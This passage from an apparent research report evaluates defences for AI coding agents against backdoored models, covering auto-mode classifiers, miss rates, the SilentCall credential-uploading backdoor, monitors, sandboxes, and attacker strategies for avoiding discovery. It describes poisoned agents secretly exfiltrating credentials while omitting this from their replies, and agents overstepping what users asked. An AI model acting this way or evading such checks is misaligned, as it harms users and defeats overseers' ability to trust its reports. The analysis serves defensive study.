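Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

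### How the automated check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system with two parts. The first scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and command output, for attempts to hijack it, and adds a warning to the agent's context if it finds one. The second is a classifier, a separate model that reviews an action before the harness runs it. It makes a quick first pass that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged.

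The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action. This should also help against a backdoored model, which might give a plausible reason for its payload. The classifier doesn't have to find the trigger, because it compares the command with what the user asked for.

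The first part is less suited to backdoors, because it looks for injected instructions and a trigger doesn't need to contain any.

Anthropic designed the classifier mainly for agents that make mistakes or go beyond what the user wanted, but says the same defence applies whatever the cause, including prompt injection and a model with goals of its own. In an early version, the full system blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

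A backdoor's payload may be easier to catch than those 52 cases, because users rarely say anything resembling consent to sending their passwords to a stranger. The remote-script request in Hu's experiment would be harder to catch, because the user had agreed to that kind of command.

Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some that the classifier missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting, such as whether a repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the rate in everyday use could be quite different.

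Anthropic also publishes the classifier's default rules. They cover most of the payloads from the poisoning experiments:

| What a poisoned agent might do | Claude Code's default in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Download a script and run it | Block |
| Permanently destroy files that existed before the session | Block |
| Open a connection that exposes the machine to the internet | Block |
| Change a pipeline file so that it sends a secret somewhere new | Block when the agent commits or pushes the change |
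| Install a package that the project already lists | Allow |
| Push a commit to the project's own repository | Allow, unless the content breaks another rule |
| Write a latent flaw into a project file | No review, because ordinary edits inside the project skip the classifier |

A rule doesn't guarantee a block, since the classifier still has to recognise that a command falls under it. For pushes, any branch protection on the hosting platform still applies. The last row matters most for comparing the two kinds of payload, because auto mode can stop a command that steals a key but lets the agent write a weak encryption setting without any check. Anthropic's reason is that users can review edits to project files afterwards through version control.

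### What the block rates would mean for 1,000 sessions

Suppose that a backdoored agent meets its trigger in 1,000 sessions. If a share *e* of sessions produce the payload and a check blocks a share *b* of payloads, the number that run is:

1,000 × *e* × (1 − *b*)

For *e*, take the 84.1% that Syros and colleagues measured for their larger model with one of their three payloads. That gives 841 payloads.

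| Check | Share blocked | Payloads that run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 841 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | About 799 |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | About 727 |
| Automated check | 89% | About 93 |

If a quarter of the sessions ran without prompts and the rest had the testers' overall block rate, about 755 payloads would run. With the automated check, the number depends on which of Anthropic's tests comes closest to a real attack. About 59 payloads would get through at Apollo's 7% miss rate, and about 143 at the 17% miss rate from the real cases of overstepping.

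This calculation combines figures from different experiments, so it isn't a forecast. Syros and colleagues left human approval out of their study and didn't test a command check. Anthropic's figures for its testers and classifier come from a different set of commands, none of which a poisoned model had produced.

The calculation also treats every payload as an independent draw from the same mixture of commands. A backdoor usually produces one fixed command, so a classifier that detects it once will probably detect it nearly every time, and one that misses it may keep missing it. For a particular backdoor, the number of payloads that run could be close to zero or close to 841.

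### Checks tested on poisoned models

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether Claude Code's or Codex's automated check stops harmful commands from a model poisoned in training. In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the models were resisting nearly all of them. A backdoored model can't provide that protection, because it was trained to carry out the attack.

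In the same evaluation, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded with full access, and 5.83% succeeded with automatic review. OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published these figures, so the current rate with review could be lower.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) came closer to the test we need. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to activate a backdoor once the system date reached 2026. On at least 99.6% of triggered requests, the agent made the tool call the user needed and added another that uploaded the user's credentials. Its reply never mentioned the upload. When the researchers put the same upload into the original model's context, over 90% of its replies mentioned it. The poisoned models had learned to leave it out because their training examples did.

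The researchers then built a monitor with two stages:

1. A small classifier sorts each tool call into safe, warning or critical. It has 66 million parameters, and its training data didn't contain the attacker's command.
2. A larger language model reads the conversation around each critical call and decides whether the user's request justifies it.

In a test of the monitor on 10,007 shell commands, the small classifier alone caught every payload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. With a 2-billion-parameter model as the second stage, the monitor still caught every payload, and false alarms fell to 1.73%. The monitor delayed each command by about half a second on average. A smaller second-stage model produced fewer false alarms but approved two payloads.

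This is encouraging, but every payload was the same upload command in a different conversation, and the conversations came from the poisoned models' training data, not from live sessions. The monitor recognised one obviously suspicious command very consistently, but the result doesn't show how many other commands it would catch.

False alarms could also limit the monitor's usefulness. In a session with 200 legitimate shell commands, a 1.73% rate would produce three or four false alarms, compared with about one at the 0.4% rate that Anthropic reports. If a person had to review each alarm, the monitor could bring back the habit of clicking "approve" that it was meant to replace.

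By contrast, safety models failed to stop the poisoned customer service and web agents that Boisvert and colleagues trained. Uploading login credentials to unfamiliar storage looks wrong in almost any coding session, but sending out a customer's details may not look wrong in a customer service or web task. Whether a check works therefore depends heavily on whether the payload looks harmful without detailed knowledge of the task.

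Another approach looks for inconsistencies instead of dangerous commands. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, 2025) describes ReAgent, which compares an agent's actions with its written reasoning. It also has the agent reconstruct the user's request from that reasoning and compares the result with the real request. ReAgent reduced attack success by up to 90% in database tasks. It could suit Kerkoporta's models, whose reasoning mentions the payload, but it would probably work less well on a model whose reasoning looks harmless.

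The people most exposed to a poisoned download may not have an automated check. Anthropic lists only its own models as supporting auto mode, and Claude Code starts a session in manual mode if the model doesn't support auto mode. Someone who connects a downloaded Qwen model to Claude Code would therefore probably see permission prompts, which makes the figure of 727 more relevant to them than 93. Pallakonda and colleagues plan to release their monitor publicly, and it doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it could help provide the missing check.

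### Sandboxes, network limits and narrow credentials

A prompt or a classifier can stop a payload only if the user or the classifier identifies it as harmful. A sandbox doesn't depend on this, because the operating system enforces a boundary around the running program whatever command started it.

With its sandbox on, Claude Code lets shell commands write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added. Anthropic says the commands can read most of the computer by default, including any credential files the user hasn't protected. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so Claude's own file and web tools run outside it, as do connected tools on the same machine. To contain those too, a user has to run all of Claude Code in a container (an isolated environment on the same computer) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

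Network limits restrict commands to an approved list of addresses, so a payload that downloads a script or uploads a key fails if the attacker's address isn't on the list. These limits don't prevent local damage, and Anthropic warns that any setup with network access can still leak data the agent can read. A short list therefore protects more than a long one, but developers need access to registries, documentation and code hosts. For its own internal use of Codex, OpenAI allows the destinations it expects Codex to need and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

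Narrow credentials limit what a command can do with an account. A token that can only read a database can't be used to delete it, so a read-only token would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. A harmful command can still read everything the token gives access to, and somebody has to create a separate token for each job.

Claude Code can also hide a credential from the commands that use it. The command receives a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox substitutes the real value when the command connects to an approved site. A payload that copied the placeholder would give the attacker nothing useful. This requires some setup because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect.

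The two main coding agents in this report have quite different default protections. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex as sandboxed by default, while Anthropic leaves Claude Code's sandbox off and relies on the classifier.

| Default for a local session | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what approves risky actions | A second model, in interactive terminal and VS Code sessions | The user, with review by a second model as an option |
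| Sandbox for shell commands | Off | On |
| Where commands can write | Anywhere the user's account can | The project folder and temporary folders |
| Network access for commands | Open | Off |

With these defaults, the Codex sandbox should stop a Kerkoporta payload from opening a connection to the attacker or changing a settings file outside the project, unless the user approves the extra access. It wouldn't stop a payload from deleting files in the project folder, because the agent needs to write there. But it keeps the project's git history read-only, so the user could recover any work they had already committed. In Claude Code, stopping any of the three payloads would depend on the classifier unless the user had turned the sandbox on.

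Neither default is safer in every respect. Codex's limits hold even if a payload looks harmless, but work often needs the network, and each request for access goes to a user who may approve it without reading. Claude Code interrupts users less and screens many more commands automatically, but a command that the classifier wrongly allows can reach everything the user's account can. Both products support using a sandbox and a classifier together, which would cover more than either alone.

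Both companies offer stronger isolation in the cloud. Codex's cloud version makes secret keys available while it sets up a project, then removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code's cloud sessions run in a virtual machine that limits network access to a list of approved addresses. The user's GitHub token stays outside the machine, and the agent gets a more limited credential. A payload in either service could still alter the project, but it couldn't read the files on a developer's laptop.

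Syros and colleagues recommend sandboxes and limited tool access but didn't measure how much either would have reduced their attacks' success rates. That experiment would be fairly easy to run because the poisoned models and payloads already exist. The researchers would only need to repeat the trials with each product's default settings.

### Speed against concealment

One could argue that execution privileges don't make poisoning more dangerous. A harmful command has to appear in a tool call before it can do anything, and at that point a person, a classifier or a sandbox can stop it, and the harness can log it. A latent flaw such as a weak encryption setting looks like ordinary code and can stay in a product for years. On this view, an attacker who switches from flaws to commands gives up the main advantage of poisoning, which is that nobody notices it.

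This objection has considerable merit. Pallakonda and colleagues' small classifier detected a payload that was not in its training data, without any information about the model. A command can also reveal the backdoor before anyone encounters the trigger. When the researchers made their poisoned models' outputs much more random than usual, the payload appeared in response to about 2 to 4% of ordinary requests. It never appeared in 12,000 trials of a model fine-tuned without the poison. The researchers knew which command to look for, however, and a real defender would need some other way to recognise it.

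But the user may still miss a command that is visible to the harness. A user who read only the summaries from the *SilentCall* agents would have had no reason to check. Logs help only if someone reads them or a program scans them. Codex can send records of approvals and tool results to a company's central monitoring system, but this is off by default.

Logs also can't undo a theft. If a payload copies a publishing key in the first minute of a session, investigators can use the log to work out which key to replace, but the attacker may already have used it.

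The attacker has to consider how many victims they can reach before someone discovers the backdoor. Suppose that a check blocks a share *b* of payloads and that someone investigates and reports a share *r* of those blocks. If the victims of successful commands never notice, the expected number of successes before the first report is:

(1 − *b*) / (*b* × *r*)

If one block in 100 leads to a report, an attacker facing the automated check's 89% block rate could expect about 12 successes before the first report. At the testers' 13.6% block rate, the figure would be about 640. The reporting rate is invented, and the formula assumes that each payload has the same independent chance of being caught. But the comparison shows that a good check stops most payloads and also gives defenders many more chances to find the backdoor. Defenders lose those chances if users dismiss every blocked command as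 a false alarm.

A dozen successes would be enough for some attackers. A thief who wants cryptocurrency keys, or the token that publishes a popular package, may need only one success and might not care if the backdoor becomes public the next day. An attacker who wants to infect many machines one at a time has much more to lose from early discovery. They might choose a trigger that appears only in certain companies' files, which would mean fewer victims but a lower chance of discovery.

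An attacker who wants lasting access to one company's product has more reason to choose a latent flaw, but may never learn whether it reached the released product. A reviewer might remove the flaw, the company might rewrite that part of the program, or another attacker might find it first. Newer models are also getting better at finding old flaws. GPT-5 mini did better on the samples that GPT-4 had mostly missed, so a flaw that seems well hidden when the attacker chooses it could be easy to find by the time the product is in use.

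The Kerkoporta payload that leaks terminal commands has the agent change a settings file, and a permission check can stop it only at that step. After that, the leak continues outside the agent's session until someone finds the altered setting.
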